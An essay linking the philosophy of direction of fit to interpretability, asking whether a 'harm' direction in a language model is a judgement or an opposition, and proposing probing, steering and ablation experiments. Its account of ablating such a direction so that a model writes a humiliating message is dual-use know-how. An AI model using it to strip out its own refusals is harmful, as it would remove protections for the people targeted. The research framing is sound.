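# Direction of fit and the evaluative directions found inside neural networks

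## Judging something harmful and being against it

Philosophers use the term "direction of fit" for a difference between beliefs and desires. A belief should match the world, so a person who finds that it doesn't has reason to give it up. With a desire, the world should change to match, and a person can keep wanting something after learning that it isn't so. The distinction comes from the study of human minds and language, but it also matters for interpretability, the field that tries to explain what neural networks do by examining their internal workings. Researchers can find patterns inside a language model that track whether something is good, harmful or preferred. Finding such a pattern doesn't settle whether it works like a belief about its object or like a desire for or against it.

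Suppose a user asks a language model to write a message that will humiliate a colleague in front of her team. Researchers have already found a pattern in the model's internal state that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. They measure this pattern while the model processes the request, and it is far stronger than for a request to congratulate the colleague on her talk.

There are two hypotheses about what they have measured. The first is that the high reading represents the message as harmful. It is then a judgement, and it is mistaken if the two colleagues trade insults like this every Friday and both enjoy it. The second is that the high reading is the model's state of being against the message. That state is neither true nor false. It pushes the model not to write the message, and it fails to achieve its aim if the model writes the message anyway.

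A person can easily judge that something is harmful without being against it. A bully choosing between three drafts of a message may correctly judge that the second is the most hurtful, and send it for that reason. A model could in principle be like the bully, representing harm accurately but having nothing in it that opposes harm. Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that believing a war or an earthquake has occurred is very different, for an AI system, from having that outcome as a goal. An observer who knows only which concepts are active inside the system can't tell which of these holds.

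Neither hypothesis requires the model to feel anything. Chalmers is willing to attribute representations and goals even to a thermostat, which can represent the temperature as 60 degrees while aiming at 70. The sensor reading and the dial setting are both temperatures, but the thermostat uses them differently. When the reading is below the setting, it runs the heating until the reading reaches the setting, rather than changing the setting to match the reading.

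### The shopping list and the detective

The standard illustration of direction of fit comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957). A man goes round a town buying what is on his shopping list, and a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If all goes well, the two lists match, but they differ in what counts as a mistake. If the shopper's list has butter on it and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and crossing out "butter" would not correct it. If the detective writes "butter" when the basket holds margarine, the mistake is in his list. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "direction of fit" is the present-day name for this difference.

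The detective's list has mind-to-world fit, like a belief, and the shopper's has world-to-mind fit, like a desire or an intention. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* uses this distinction to separate cognitive states (believing, suspecting and expecting), which are true or false, from conative states (desiring, wishing and hoping), which are satisfied or unsatisfied. Philosophers disagree about exactly what "should" means in "should match", but the example does not depend on the answer.

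Anscombe's example raises a problem for interpretability because the words on a list don't show whose it is. A stranger who found one of the lists could read every item and still not know whether it recorded purchases or told someone what to buy. Researchers who find a pattern for harm inside a model are in much the same position. They may have learned that the pattern represents harm without learning whether the model uses it to judge that something is harmful or to steer away from it.

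One way to find out would be to watch what a state does, since desires move people to act and beliefs, on a common view, do not. Holton's *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation* traces this view back at least to David Hume and contrasts it with Immanuel Kant's view that judging an act right can be enough to move someone to do it. The modern Humean theory of motivation holds that belief is never enough to move someone to act. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), a woman may believe that an antibiotic cures a certain infection and do nothing about it. She takes the drug if she also believes that she has the infection and either wants to be rid of it or judges that she ought to treat it.

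The best-known argument for the Humean theory is based on direction of fit. *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit* (Law 2007) sets it out in four steps: cognitive states have mind-to-world fit; motivational states have world-to-mind fit; no single state can have both; so no cognitive state is a motivational state. Law rejects the third step, as do many of the theory's opponents. Other anti-Humeans accept that motivation requires a desire but hold that a moral belief can produce that desire.

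Humeans accept that beliefs affect what people do. Law's example is the belief that the building is on fire, which sends people straight to the exits. The Humean explanation is that this belief combines with a desire not to burn, which nearly everyone already has. The desire is easy to overlook because people act on the belief so quickly and reliably. It would be just as easy to overlook in a language model. If training has given the model a general tendency to avoid harm, its judgement that a message is harmful will regularly precede a refusal, and that judgement alone will look from outside like opposition.

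Moral philosophers ask a similar question about what people are doing when they call something wrong. Expressivists hold that moral sentences are conventional devices for expressing "pro and con attitudes", not beliefs (van Roojen 2015, *Expressivism*). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism* adds a second thesis, that these attitudes make up the meaning of the sentences. A. J. Ayer, whose theory was a forerunner of expressivism, treated "Lying is wrong" as equivalent to "Lying!!", with the exclamation marks showing disapproval. To explain how expressing disapproval differs from reporting it, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism* compares booing something with stating that one dislikes it. Only the statement can be false. If expressivism is right, the two hypotheses about the humiliating message are the same for the word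 "wrong", because to judge the message wrong already is to be against it. They remain distinct for "harmful", at least where that means the message would cause the colleague distress, because a person can accept that it would and not mind. So it matters whether researchers build their pattern from examples that people labelled "harmful" or "wrong". A result about a language model could show whether judging and opposing are separable in a system that produces moral sentences fluently, but it could not settle what human moral sentences mean.

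### Activations, probes, steering and ablation

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes how the model processes them. The model converts each token into a vector, or list of numbers, and passes it through a long series of layers. At each layer, information moves from earlier tokens to later ones, and then a small network reworks each token's vector. The last token's vector at the last layer determines the probabilities for the next word. An activation, written *x* below, is the vector for one token at one layer. In real models it has thousands of entries.

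A direction is a fixed vector *w* in a model's activation space. The linear representation hypothesis is the assumption that a model represents a concept such as harm by how far its activation lies along some direction. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) lists non-linear shapes as an alternative. The assumption seems to hold better for some behaviours than for others. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compared 36 datasets and found that adding a direction changed behaviour more dependably where the individual pairs of examples pointed the same way in activation space.

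The simplest way to get a direction is to average the activations over a set of harmful requests, average them over a set of harmless ones, and subtract the second average from the first. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes this "difference-in-means" vector as a widely used estimator. The method yields a separate candidate for every layer and token position, so researchers have to choose among them.

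The other common way is to train a probe, a small model that predicts a label or a number from the activation alone. A linear probe computes

score = *w*·*x* + *b*

where *w*·*x* means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts *w* and *b* until the scores agree with the labels as closely as possible. Herrmann and Levinstein compare a probe to a brain scan that has to reveal, without any access to the question, whether the person in the scanner thinks a claim is true.

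Probes only read. To find out whether the model makes any use of a direction, researchers change the activation in the middle of the computation and let the model carry on from there. In steering they add a multiple of the direction:

*x* becomes *x* + *cw*

A positive *c* pushes the activation further along the direction, and a negative *c* pulls it back. In ablation they remove whatever part of the activation lies along the direction:

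*x* becomes *x* − (*w*·*x*)*w*

*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) presents the two operations side by side. The second formula works only if *w* has length 1, so researchers rescale the vector first, a step that *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) states explicitly. With a vector of length 2, the formula would subtract four times the correct amount and reverse the activation's component along the direction.

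A model with two-number activations illustrates the arithmetic. Let *w* = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, let *b* = −4, and let the humiliating request produce *x* = (5, 5). The probe score is 3 + 4 − 4 = 3. Steering with *c* = −2 gives (3.8, 3.4) and a score of 1. Ablation gives (0.8, −0.6) and a score of −4, as it would for any request. Steering shifts every request's score by the same amount, so a harmful request still scores above a harmless one. Ablation removes the part of their difference that lies along this direction at this layer.

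### Why a high score and a steering effect fit both hypotheses

A probe finds whatever correlates with its labels. Suppose the model contains two separate states, a judgement that a request is harmful and an opposition to carrying it out, and that in the training examples it opposes exactly the requests it judges harmful. The opposition then predicts the label "harmful" as well as the judgement does, and nothing in the fitting procedure favours one over the other.

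A difference-in-means vector mixes the judgement that a request is harmful with opposition to it if the two always occur together in the training examples. Suppose the judgement lies along a direction *u* and the opposition along a direction *v*, where *u* and *v* are perpendicular and have length 1. Suppose also that each state has strength 1 on harmful requests and 0 on harmless ones, and that everything else averages out. The difference between the average activations is then *u* + *v*, an equal mixture of the two. A request that the model judges harmful but does not oppose will score half as far above the harmless baseline as the harmful training examples did. So will a request that it opposes only for some other reason, such as tedium. Real activations are more complicated, but the problem arises even in this simple case. More examples of the same kind would only estimate the mixture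 more precisely. Separating the two states requires examples in which one is present without the other.

Both hypotheses therefore predict a high score for the humiliating message. Chalmers observes that probing suits belief-like states but does not obviously extend to goals, because training a probe requires independent knowledge of what it is meant to detect, and researchers can look up facts about the world more easily than facts about a model's goals. A probe trained on facts about the requests could still find a desire, however, because a desire can vary with those facts as closely as a belief does.

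Steering tests what the state does, but it can leave open whether the direction carries opposition to harm or the judgement that something is harmful. Suppose researchers subtract the direction and the model, which had been refusing, writes the message. They may have removed its opposition. But the model would also write the message if they had removed the judgement, because it would then treat the message as harmless banter, and its general tendency to avoid harm, still intact elsewhere in the network, would have nothing to act on. Ablation leaves the same ambiguity.

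Herrmann and Levinstein make effects of this kind a requirement for belief. One of their four conditions for calling a representation belief-like is "use", which means that the model has to rely on the representation in working out what to write. Their example is a person who is going out in the rain, wants to stay dry, and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. A model that represents it as true that umbrellas keep people dry recommends the umbrella. If someone pushes that representation towards falsity, the model in their imagined case recommends the newspaper. The intervention has changed a belief, and this changes the advice because the prompt already included the wish to stay dry.

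Ordinary explanations of action have this structure too. A thirsty man goes to the fridge because he wants a drink and believes there is one inside. He would stay on the couch if he stopped being thirsty or came to believe the fridge was empty. Someone who saw only that he had stopped getting up could not tell whether his desire or his belief had changed. Anti-Humeans have even less reason to treat a change in behaviour as a sign of a desire, since they think some beliefs can move people to act without one.

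Chalmers's survey of theories of mental content helps explain why probing and steering together don't settle whether a network is against harm or only judges things harmful. These theories explain a state's content by the information it carries about the world, the way the system uses it, or both. Probing gives evidence about the information, and steering gives evidence about the use. Together they can make a good case that a direction's content concerns harm, but the shopper's list and the detective's also have the same content, so someone could check every item on both without learning which was which.

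A case in which the judgement and the opposition should lead to different behaviour would help. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs would be as useful to a deceptive model as to an honest one, though the two would behave quite differently. The humiliating message allows a similar comparison. We could give the model a new task, picking which of two insults will wound a character in a play more deeply, and steer upwards along the direction on the first insult only. The model should pick the first insult more often if the direction carries the judgement of harm, because it would take that insult to be the more wounding, and less often if the direction carries opposition. The comparison depends on the assumption that the new task changes the model's aim without changing the direction's role.

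## Which account of direction of fit can be applied to an activation

The claim that a belief "should match the world" can mean that beliefs tend to change when they are false, or that a false belief is defective even if it never changes. In *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, Sobel and Copp (2001) call accounts of the first kind descriptive, because they concern how states behave, and accounts of the second kind normative, because they concern how states ought to behave.

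Researchers can observe how a state inside a network behaves but not how it ought to behave, though they may use a standard for how it ought to behave to decide what counts as a mistake. The philosophers who developed these accounts were writing about people, so applying any of the accounts to a network goes beyond what they argued.

### Smith's dispositional account

Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, gave the best-known descriptive account, which he reworded in his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*. In the 1994 version, a belief that *p*, where *p* is any claim, "tends to go out of existence" when the person has "a perception with the content that not p". A desire that *p* "tends to endure" given the same perception, and it disposes the person to bring it about that *p*. For example, someone who believes the kitchen is clean normally stops believing it when they see a sink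 full of dishes. If they want the kitchen to be clean, they go on wanting it after seeing the dishes and are inclined to start washing up.

Smith offered this as a rough and partial statement. It concerns what a state would do if a contrary perception occurred, so it covers beliefs that nobody ever challenges. That suits work on neural networks, because researchers can run a model on a conversation, then run it again with one sentence changed.

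The condition on desire requires a state to persist despite contrary perceptions and to dispose its holder to act, but a state can do one without the other. A stubborn belief persists without moving anyone to act. A state could also move people to act until contrary perceptions dislodge it, which is roughly how some anti-Humeans think of moral beliefs.

This looseness matters because Smith used the definition to argue that a motivating reason always involves a desire. He held that having a motivating reason involves having a goal, that having a goal means being in a state that the world must fit, and that only desires are such states. Mary Clayton Coleman objects that no single conception of direction of fit supports every stage of his defence. With Smith's definition, this problem could arise because the tendency to give way to contrary perceptions excludes beliefs from the class of goals,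 while the disposition to act makes a desire seem like a goal. A Humean can reply that the argument doesn't depend on his particular definition and that a better one might work at every stage.

A researcher could make the same mistake with a network. Suppose a direction's reading stays high after the model learns something that ought to lower it, and the researcher concludes that the model has a goal. The evidence supports only the conclusion that the state persists. The researcher would need a separate experiment to test whether the state disposes the model to bring anything about.

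### What a network could perceive

To apply Smith's account to a language model, a researcher has to decide what stands in for the world. The facts about the colleague can't do this directly, because the model can reach them only through text. The nearest thing to a perception is a passage in the context, which is all the text available to the model at that point, including documents and the output of any software it can operate. For example, the passage "She and I trade insults like this every Friday" has the content that the message is harmless.

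"Going out of existence" also has to be redefined for activations. Information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones, so nothing the user adds can change the activations for the words of the original request, whether they represent a judgement or an opposition. The conversation doesn't change the network's weights either (the numbers that training fixes and that determine how the model processes any text), so the model's general tendency to react to such requests also stays the same. The reading can fall only at later tokens. Researchers should therefore measure the direction after the new sentence, for instance at the last token before the model replies, and compare it with the reading at the same place in a conversation where the user adds something irrelevant of about the same length.

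Even then, the new sentence may not change an ordinary belief, because the model may not accept the sentence. People who want harmful text from a model sometimes claim that it is for a play. A model trained to expect this trick may still represent the message as harmful, and under Smith's definition its judgement would look like a desire.

Sobel and Copp find the same difficulty in the human case. Smith's 1987 wording mentioned "a perception that not p". Saying that a woman perceives that the road is wet implies that she believes it is wet, so that wording uses belief to explain belief. The phrase "with the content" avoids this circularity, because she can have an experience of a wet road and take it for an illusion. But an experience that she takes for an illusion doesn't remove her belief that the road is dry. Experienced drivers often see what look like puddles ahead on a hot, dry road,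 and they have no tendency to stop believing that it is dry.

Law doesn't think Smith can be defended by relying on the words "tends to". On this defence, sugar keeps its disposition to dissolve even when someone drops it into water that is already saturated, and the driver's belief may likewise have a disposition to give way that her knowledge of mirages blocks. In Law's counterexample, a teacher draws two lines, measures them to be sure they are equal, and then adds the arrowheads of the Müller-Lyer illusion, which make one look longer. His belief that they are equal survives, and there seems to be no reason to credit it with a hidden tendency to disappear.

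Sobel and Copp argue that two other repairs also fail. Smith could require the person to take the perception as evidence against *p*, but taking something as evidence is already a belief. He could instead allow any kind of state with the content that not *p*, but then too many states would count as beliefs. An intention to visit Paris would count as one, because a new desire not to visit tends to remove it. So would a desire to see Paris, because a settled contentment with never having seen it tends to remove that desire.

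Circularity of this kind is a serious fault in a definition of belief. Lloyd Humberstone, who has his own account of direction of fit, thought Smith was clearly not offering a definition, though Sobel and Copp read him as doing so. The circularity matters less in an experiment, because researchers can test whether a particular direction behaves like a belief without defining belief from scratch. In a separate run, they can ask the model whether the message comes from a play, or apply a probe that someone else has trained to distinguish statements the model accepts from those it rejects. They can then test the harm direction only in conversations where the model accepts the new fact. The result depends on having already identified one belief-like state, and the conditions Herrmann and Levinstein propose are one way to do that.

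Sobel and Copp also describe people whose beliefs and desires Smith's definition misclassifies. Fred is sure it won't rain, and stays sure even when he sees enormous black clouds approaching and agrees that it looks like rain. Jim is sure that 2 + 2 = 4, and no appearance to the contrary could change his mind. By Smith's test, both would have desires. Sue roots for the 49ers, an American football team, but only until they start losing, so by the same test she would have a belief that they will win. Law adds a real case from the economist Amartya Sen, who reported that Indian women typically rated their health higher than the men rated theirs, although it was no better. Sen suggested that the women had less access to care and had stopped wanting what they knew they wouldn't get.

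These cases affect which requests make good tests. Some requests, such as one for instructions on poisoning a reservoir, are like Jim's sum, because no plausible context would make them harmless. A reading that stays high for such a request is not evidence about direction of fit, since an accurate judgement would stay high too. The humiliating message is a better test because its harm depends on the relationship between the two colleagues. Sue and the women in Sen's report raise the opposite problem, because a reading that drops may belong to a desire that has adapted to disappointment.

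Smith suggested that some troublesome desires would still show up in betting, since a person who wants *p* will be willing to buy tickets in a lottery with *p* as the prize. Sobel and Copp answer that some things can't be prizes. In their example, Sue wants the 49ers to beat their opponents, and she wouldn't be satisfied if an official awarded them the game. This objection is weaker for gambles offered to a language model, because a researcher can choose the outcome. The prize could be the removal of a humiliating message, and researchers could see whether the model gives anything up for a better chance of it.

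Sobel and Copp conclude that direction of fit may be no more than a metaphor. They don't reject functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by what they do, but they think a plausible version would distinguish beliefs from desires by a wide range of roles, including their roles in inference. An experimenter therefore has reason to treat meeting Smith's definition as one sign among several, and to look for more than one kind of evidence before calling a direction a judgement or an opposition.

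### Humberstone and Gregory on what ought to happen

Humberstone's account replaces Smith's tendencies with intentions about one's own states:

for belief: Intend(¬B*p* / ¬*p*)

for desire: Intend(*p* / W*p*)

Here B*p* means the person believes *p*, W*p* means she wants *p*, ¬ means "not", and the slash means "given that". Someone who believes the kitchen is clean also intends not to believe it if it isn't. Someone who wants the kitchen clean also intends that it be clean, given that she wants it. The account explains why a false belief is a mistake by the person's own standards, even if she never discovers it. Fred's confidence about the weather is a belief because he intends not to be wrong about the rain, even if he carries out that intention badly.

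One difficulty is that people disown some of their desires. A man who is giving up smoking may badly want a cigarette and intend never to have another. Humberstone accepted that "intend" was too strong a word for such cases but did not offer a replacement. The account is also circular, because an intention has world-to-mind fit, so Humberstone explains both directions using a state that already has one of them. A defender could answer that the account still explains something about how belief, desire and intention are related, even if someone with no grasp of the distinction couldn't learn it from the account.

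Circularity is a bigger problem for this account than for Smith's when the subject is a network. To show that a harm direction is a judgement, researchers would have to find a second state in the model that represents the first, then show that the second state is an intention about the first and not just a belief. They would then face the original problem of telling the two kinds of state apart. The developers' intentions about the model's states would not help. Developers intend the model not to judge harmless messages harmful, but they also intend it not to oppose harmless messages, so their intentions are consistent with the direction being either a judgement or a state of opposition.

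Gregory (2012), in *Changing direction on direction of fit*, argues that Humberstone's analysis faces a problem similar to a standard objection to Smith's. On Gregory's own account, beliefs are states that we have reason to change in light of the world, and desires are states that give us reason to change the world. This account doesn't mention perception, so the mirage isn't a problem for it. The road is dry, so the driver has no reason to change her belief that it is. Fred does have a reason to change his mind about the rain, and he is unreasonable not to, but his belief is still a belief rather than a wish.

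Law makes a similar point about normative accounts. An account on which beliefs ought to give way to contrary perceptions has to require that the perceptions are accurate, or at least that we have no independent reason to doubt them. Law thinks this amounts to the familiar advice to proportion belief to the evidence.

Sobel and Copp have two objections to normative accounts. First, if the norms relate a state to the world, they require beliefs to be true, whereas desires can only be satisfied, and the difference between truth and satisfaction is what needed explaining. If the norms instead relate a state to other mental states, such as perceptual experiences, the trouble about perception returns. The second objection is that the norms follow from what beliefs and desires are, so the norms cannot explain what they are. Beliefs ought to follow the evidence because of what beliefs already are,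 just as murder is wrong because of what murderers do.

Gregory claims to avoid both objections. *Direction of Fit Accounts of Belief and Desire Revisited* (2010) also recommends a normative reading to save the metaphor, but warns Humeans that Kantians can accept that reading too. Even if Sobel and Copp are right that norms don't make a state a belief, norms could still correctly separate beliefs from desires. The second objection is about what explains the boundary between them, and someone can sort states correctly without being able to explain why the sorting works.

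It is hard to say when there is reason to change a network's state. Suppose the harm reading is high for the Friday insults that both colleagues enjoy. The developers have a reason to correct the model if this state is a false judgement that the insults are harmful, but also if it is misplaced opposition to them, because a model that refuses harmless jokes is irritating to use. These are different reasons, and the activations don't show which one applies. It is also unclear whether a network has reasons of its own or only its developers do.

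Gregory's account therefore gives researchers a standard for assessing a state but no test for identifying it. Once other evidence has shown that a direction carries a judgement, the standard explains why the direction's accuracy about real harm matters, and why a high reading for the Friday insults counts against it. The standard yields a prediction only if we assume that the model usually corrects its mistakes when the context reveals them, and that prediction is very close to Smith's.

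### Archer and Tenenbaum on inference

Smith, Humberstone and Gregory all connect direction of fit with change, whether actual, intended or justified. Archer, in *Reconceiving Direction of Fit*, thinks this is a mistake. Someone who assumes a claim for the sake of argument, or fantasizes that it is true, isn't obliged to drop it on learning that it is false. Yet assuming and fantasizing seem to have the same direction of fit as belief, since they represent things as being a certain way. Archer's explanation is that belief aims at truth and the other two don't. On this view, whether a state is subject to revision depends on its aim, which is separate from its direction of fit.

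Archer explains direction of fit by the inferences a state can take part in. "The office door is shut" and "If the office door is shut, then Professor Smith is away" together support the conclusion that Professor Smith is away. If the command "Shut the office door!" replaces the first sentence, the conclusion no longer follows, because someone can give the command while the door is open. Archer likens beliefs to the statement and desires to the command. On this account, fantasies have the same direction of fit as beliefs. A man dressed as Harry Potter at a convention can reason validly from "I am Harry Potter" and "If I am Harry Potter, then Voldemort killed my parents" without believing either the first premise or the conclusion.

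Commands support inferences. "Fight for freedom!" seems to follow from "Fight for freedom or acquiesce to authoritarianism!" and "Do not acquiesce to authoritarianism!" Archer argues that obeying the first two commands guarantees obeying the third, whereas in an ordinary valid argument the truth of the premises guarantees the truth of the conclusion. A state has mind-to-world fit if its content and the person's attitude to that content together yield something that can be true or false.

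Sobel and Copp's complaint about truth and satisfaction seems to apply to Archer's account too, since it relies on the idea of a state that can be true or false. But we can recognise such states by their role in inference before we have a theory of truth, and Sobel and Copp themselves expect beliefs and desires to differ in their inferential roles.

We can also test a direction by what the model infers when we steer along it. Suppose we give a model a harmless message to the colleague and an arbitrary rule: answer "cedar" if the message would hurt her and "birch" if it wouldn't. We then steer upwards along the harm direction. If the direction carries the judgement that the message would hurt her, the model should answer "cedar" more often, because the rule links that judgement to that word. If the direction instead carries opposition to sending the message, the model has no such reason to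 change its answer, so it should keep answering "birch" or perhaps decline to take part. Swapping the two words in half of the trials would show whether steering had merely made one of them more likely.

This test is useful, but it has two limits. First, a model might infer from its own opposition that the message must be hurtful, much as people sometimes infer from their unease that there is a danger they haven't identified. Researchers could check for this by steering along a direction connected with some other ground for opposition, such as tedium, and seeing whether "cedar" becomes more common too. Second, on Archer's theory, assumptions and fantasies can serve as premises just as beliefs can, so a positive result would show that the direction carries something with mind-to-world fit, but not that the model believes it.

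Sergio Tenenbaum also connects direction of fit with reasoning, but doubts that it can do what philosophers want from it. *A State of Besire* (2021) summarises his view as holding that evidence ought to guide reasoning about what is true, and a vision of the good ought to guide reasoning about what to do. Tenenbaum thinks the best version of direction of fit concerns the step from a "prima facie" attitude, which is how a matter first strikes someone, to an "all-out" attitude, which is their settled view. A driver takes this step in theoretical reasoning when she first takes the road to be wet and then decides that it is dry, and someone tempted by a cake takes it in practical reasoning when he decides not to eat it.

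Tenenbaum argues that no one can draw even this distinction without circularity, and that it doesn't capture what Anscombe's example illustrates. He explains the example by saying that the shopper and the detective make different kinds of mistake in inference. The shopper goes wrong in moving from a general instruction, butter, to a particular packet of margarine, while the detective goes wrong in moving from a particular packet he sees to the general description he writes down.

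These doubts are serious for anyone who hopes to define belief and desire by direction of fit, or to prove the Humean theory with it, but interpretability researchers need less from the distinction. Tenenbaum accepts that it helps explain how theoretical and practical enquiry differ, and this suggests an experiment. We can change the reasons for sending the humiliating message without changing the evidence about its effects. Suppose the user adds that a donor will give £10,000 to a children's hospital if the message is sent, and that the colleague will be just as upset. The donation doesn't affect whether the message will hurt her, so a judgement that it will should not change. If the reading falls, the direction probably represents something closer to a stance on whether to send the message. If the reading doesn't change, we learn much less, because people often keep a desire after acquiring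 another that conflicts with it. A model could likewise remain just as strongly against the insult while also favouring the donation.

### A line in a play and a message already sent

Smith's account gives the most direct predictions about a network, provided the model accepts the new fact and researchers distinguish persistence from the disposition to act. The predictions also depend on which new fact we choose. Suppose the user explains that the humiliating message is a line in a play and that the colleague is a character. If the reading measures a judgement that the message will hurt someone, it should fall, because nobody will be hurt. If it measures an opposition, it may also fall, even though Smith says that desires persist.

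But the news about the play removes the reason for the model's desire, rather than showing that the desire is unsatisfied. A woman who wants to leave a building because she thinks it is on fire will stop wanting to leave when she learns that the alarm is a drill. *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?* gives a similar case, in which someone stops wanting to vote for a party after seeing evidence that there are no good reasons to. An opposition that rests on the harm should therefore fade along with the judgement, so a fall in the reading fits both hypotheses. A reading that stays high is also hard to interpret, because the model may distrust the user or may oppose cruel language even in fiction.

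A better test leaves the harm in place and changes whether the unwanted thing has happened. Suppose the model is managing a team's chat channel and can edit or delete posts. The record shows that the user posted the humiliating message two minutes ago and that the colleague hasn't opened it. The user now asks for a summary of the morning's posts. A judgement only has to register that the message is now in the channel and will hurt the colleague when she reads it. An opposition should persist after the message is posted and incline the model towards undoing it, so the model should be inclined to suggest deleting the post or to offer help with an apology.

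This "already done" test also helps researchers tell whether a direction is connected with the outcome or only with the act of refusing. The two are hard to separate when a user asks for a harmful message, because refusing is the obvious way to oppose it. In the chat channel, the user asks for a summary, so there is nothing harmful to refuse. A direction that only triggers refusals should either have no effect here or make the model decline a harmless task. On Smith's account, a desire disposes its owner to bring something about, which may require different actions as circumstances change.

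Researchers can't distinguish a judgement of harm from opposition to the message by the reading alone, because the message is still hurtful after the user posts it and both should stay high. An offer to delete the post isn't enough either, because a judgement of harm combined with a general tendency to prevent harm would produce the same offer. Researchers would have to ablate the direction and check whether the model can still say that the post will hurt the colleague and whether it still offers to delete it.

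| The model says the post will hurt her | The model offers to remove the post | What the result suggests about the ablated direction |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | It carried the opposition, or something else on the way from judgement to action |
| No | No | It carried the judgement, and the offer stopped for lack of a premise; or it carried both |
| No | Yes | It carried the judgement, and the opposition doesn't depend on it |
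| Yes | Yes | It carried neither, or the model can get the same information elsewhere |

The first row is the strongest evidence for opposition because the model keeps the judgement and loses only the inclination to act on it. For comparison, the researchers would still need a harmless case. They could put a harmless post with a misspelt name in the channel and see whether the model offers to correct it. If ablation also stops that offer, the direction probably concerns taking the initiative in general rather than harm.

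The test also requires that the post can still be undone. *A State of Besire* points out that hope survives strong evidence against it and ends only when the evidence is conclusive. If Brown's boss tells him that he won't get a raise, he stops believing that he will, but he may go on hoping until he sees his next pay cheque. Other desire-like states can lapse in the same way, as contentment and adapted preferences show. If the colleague has already read the message and nobody can delete it, a model's opposition to it might lapse because there is nothing left to change, so a fall in the reading at that point would not show that the state being read had been a judgement.

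Researchers could therefore run the chat case in three versions. In the first, the message has probably gone out, according to the record. In the second, the record confirms that the message is in the channel, but the model can still delete it. In the third, the whole team has read it and the platform doesn't allow deletion. A belief that the message hadn't gone out should weaken in the first version and disappear in the second. A hope that it hadn't could last through the first, while a desire to have it gone should still be active in the second. Researchers could look for offers to delete the message in the second version, then use the third to test whether whatever produced those offers persists when no action can help.

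## Descriptive and directive content in single internal states

Smith, Humberstone, Gregory and Archer wrote about the beliefs and desires of whole people. A direction in a model's activations is only part of a system, more like the firing of a group of brain cells than a person's opinion. Other philosophers have developed accounts for parts like these. They ask whether a part has any content at all and, if so, whether that content is descriptive (about what is the case) or directive (about what is to be done). The harm direction might cause refusals without representing anything, just as a doorstop keeps a door still without representing "stop moving here".

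### Millikan and the hen's food call

Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, starts from Anscombe's two lists and explains the difference between them by their functions. Roughly, the "proper function" of a type of thing is whatever things of that type have done that explains why more of them keep appearing. They may seldom perform that function. For example, the eyeblink reflex shuts the eye whenever an object comes too close, and usually nothing would have entered the eye anyway, but the reflex exists because it sometimes keeps something out.

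On Millikan's account, a representation is directive if its function is to guide the mechanisms that use it to bring about what it represents. Desires and blueprints are examples. A descriptive representation's content is a condition that must hold for the mechanisms that use it to do their own jobs as designed. For example, someone may use the belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet to stay dry, or to work out whether Susan has returned the umbrella. Both uses require an umbrella to be in the closet.

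Some representations are both descriptive and directive. When a hen finds food, she makes a call that brings her chicks to it. The call has the function of getting the chicks to the food, so it is directive, and means something like "come here now and eat!" The chicks get fed only if there is food where she is calling, so the call is also descriptive, and means "here's food now". Millikan calls such representations "pushmi-pullyu", after a Doctor Dolittle animal with a head at each end. She assumes that the call leads directly to the action, without the chick forming a belief about the food, consulting its desire to eat and concluding that it should go. To use a purely descriptive representation, the chick would have to combine it with a goal and work out what to do, so Millikan thinks pushmi-pullyu representations are more primitive.

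Suppose several parts of a language model use the harm direction. One part answers questions about the colleague's feelings, another compares insults for a play, and a third determines whether the model refuses. If they all work properly only when a high reading accompanies a message that would hurt someone, the direction is descriptive. If its function is to get the rest of the model to prevent the hurt, it is directive. It would be a pushmi-pullyu representation, meaning both "this will hurt her" and "don't let it", if it had that function, worked properly only when the message was hurtful, and led to action without the model first combining a judgement with an aim.

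A pushmi-pullyu direction would represent a single state that is both descriptive and directive, just as the hen's single call is both a report and a summons. Better examples couldn't split such a state in two, but they could separate the two states mixed in *u* + *v*.

The eyeblink reflex also shows why false alarms are weak evidence about content. A model's harm direction could have the function of preventing harm even if the model refuses dozens of harmless jokes for every cruel message it declines to write.

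In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga argues that Millikan's wider theory makes every representation a pushmi-pullyu. In that theory, every representation has a "consumer", a mechanism whose function is to respond to it by producing some effect. If a representation directs whatever effect it is supposed to have on its consumer, then even the umbrella belief is partly an instruction. *Against representations with two directions of fit* (2014) argues the opposite, that nothing can have both directions of fit.

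Artiga's objection is the bigger problem for interpretability, because every direction that affects a model's output also affects later layers. If that were enough for directive content, calling the harm direction directive would be uninformative. A defender of Millikan could reply that the umbrella belief isn't supposed to produce any particular action, since its effect depends on what the person wants. This reply is plausible, but it means that researchers need to know how many different uses a direction has, which they can't learn by steering on one kind of request.

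### Butlin on instructions and values

A state that regularly leads to an action might be an instruction to perform it, or it might describe the action as having a certain value. Butlin (2021), in *Directive Content*, points out that philosophers have given little attention to what determines which of these it is. He finds the case for the Liberal View, which might seem the natural default, less conclusive than it first appears, and sees much merit in an alternative, the Strict View.

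The distinction adds a third possibility to the two hypotheses about the humiliating message. The direction might carry the judgement that writing the message would be a bad thing to do. This differs from the judgement that the message will hurt the colleague, because it is about one of the model's own options. Unlike opposition, this judgement can also be mistaken. The donation test can't separate the two. The donation makes sending the message a better option, so a reading that falls when the user mentions the donation could be an updated estimate of the action's value.

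Several philosophers, including Butlin, hold that the more closely a representation is tied to behaviour, the more directive content it has. The idea comes partly from David Lewis's work on signalling games, in which a sender observes the world and sends a signal to a receiver, who acts on it. The signal is an instruction if the receiver always responds to it in the same way, and a description if the receiver deliberates or responds differently in different situations.

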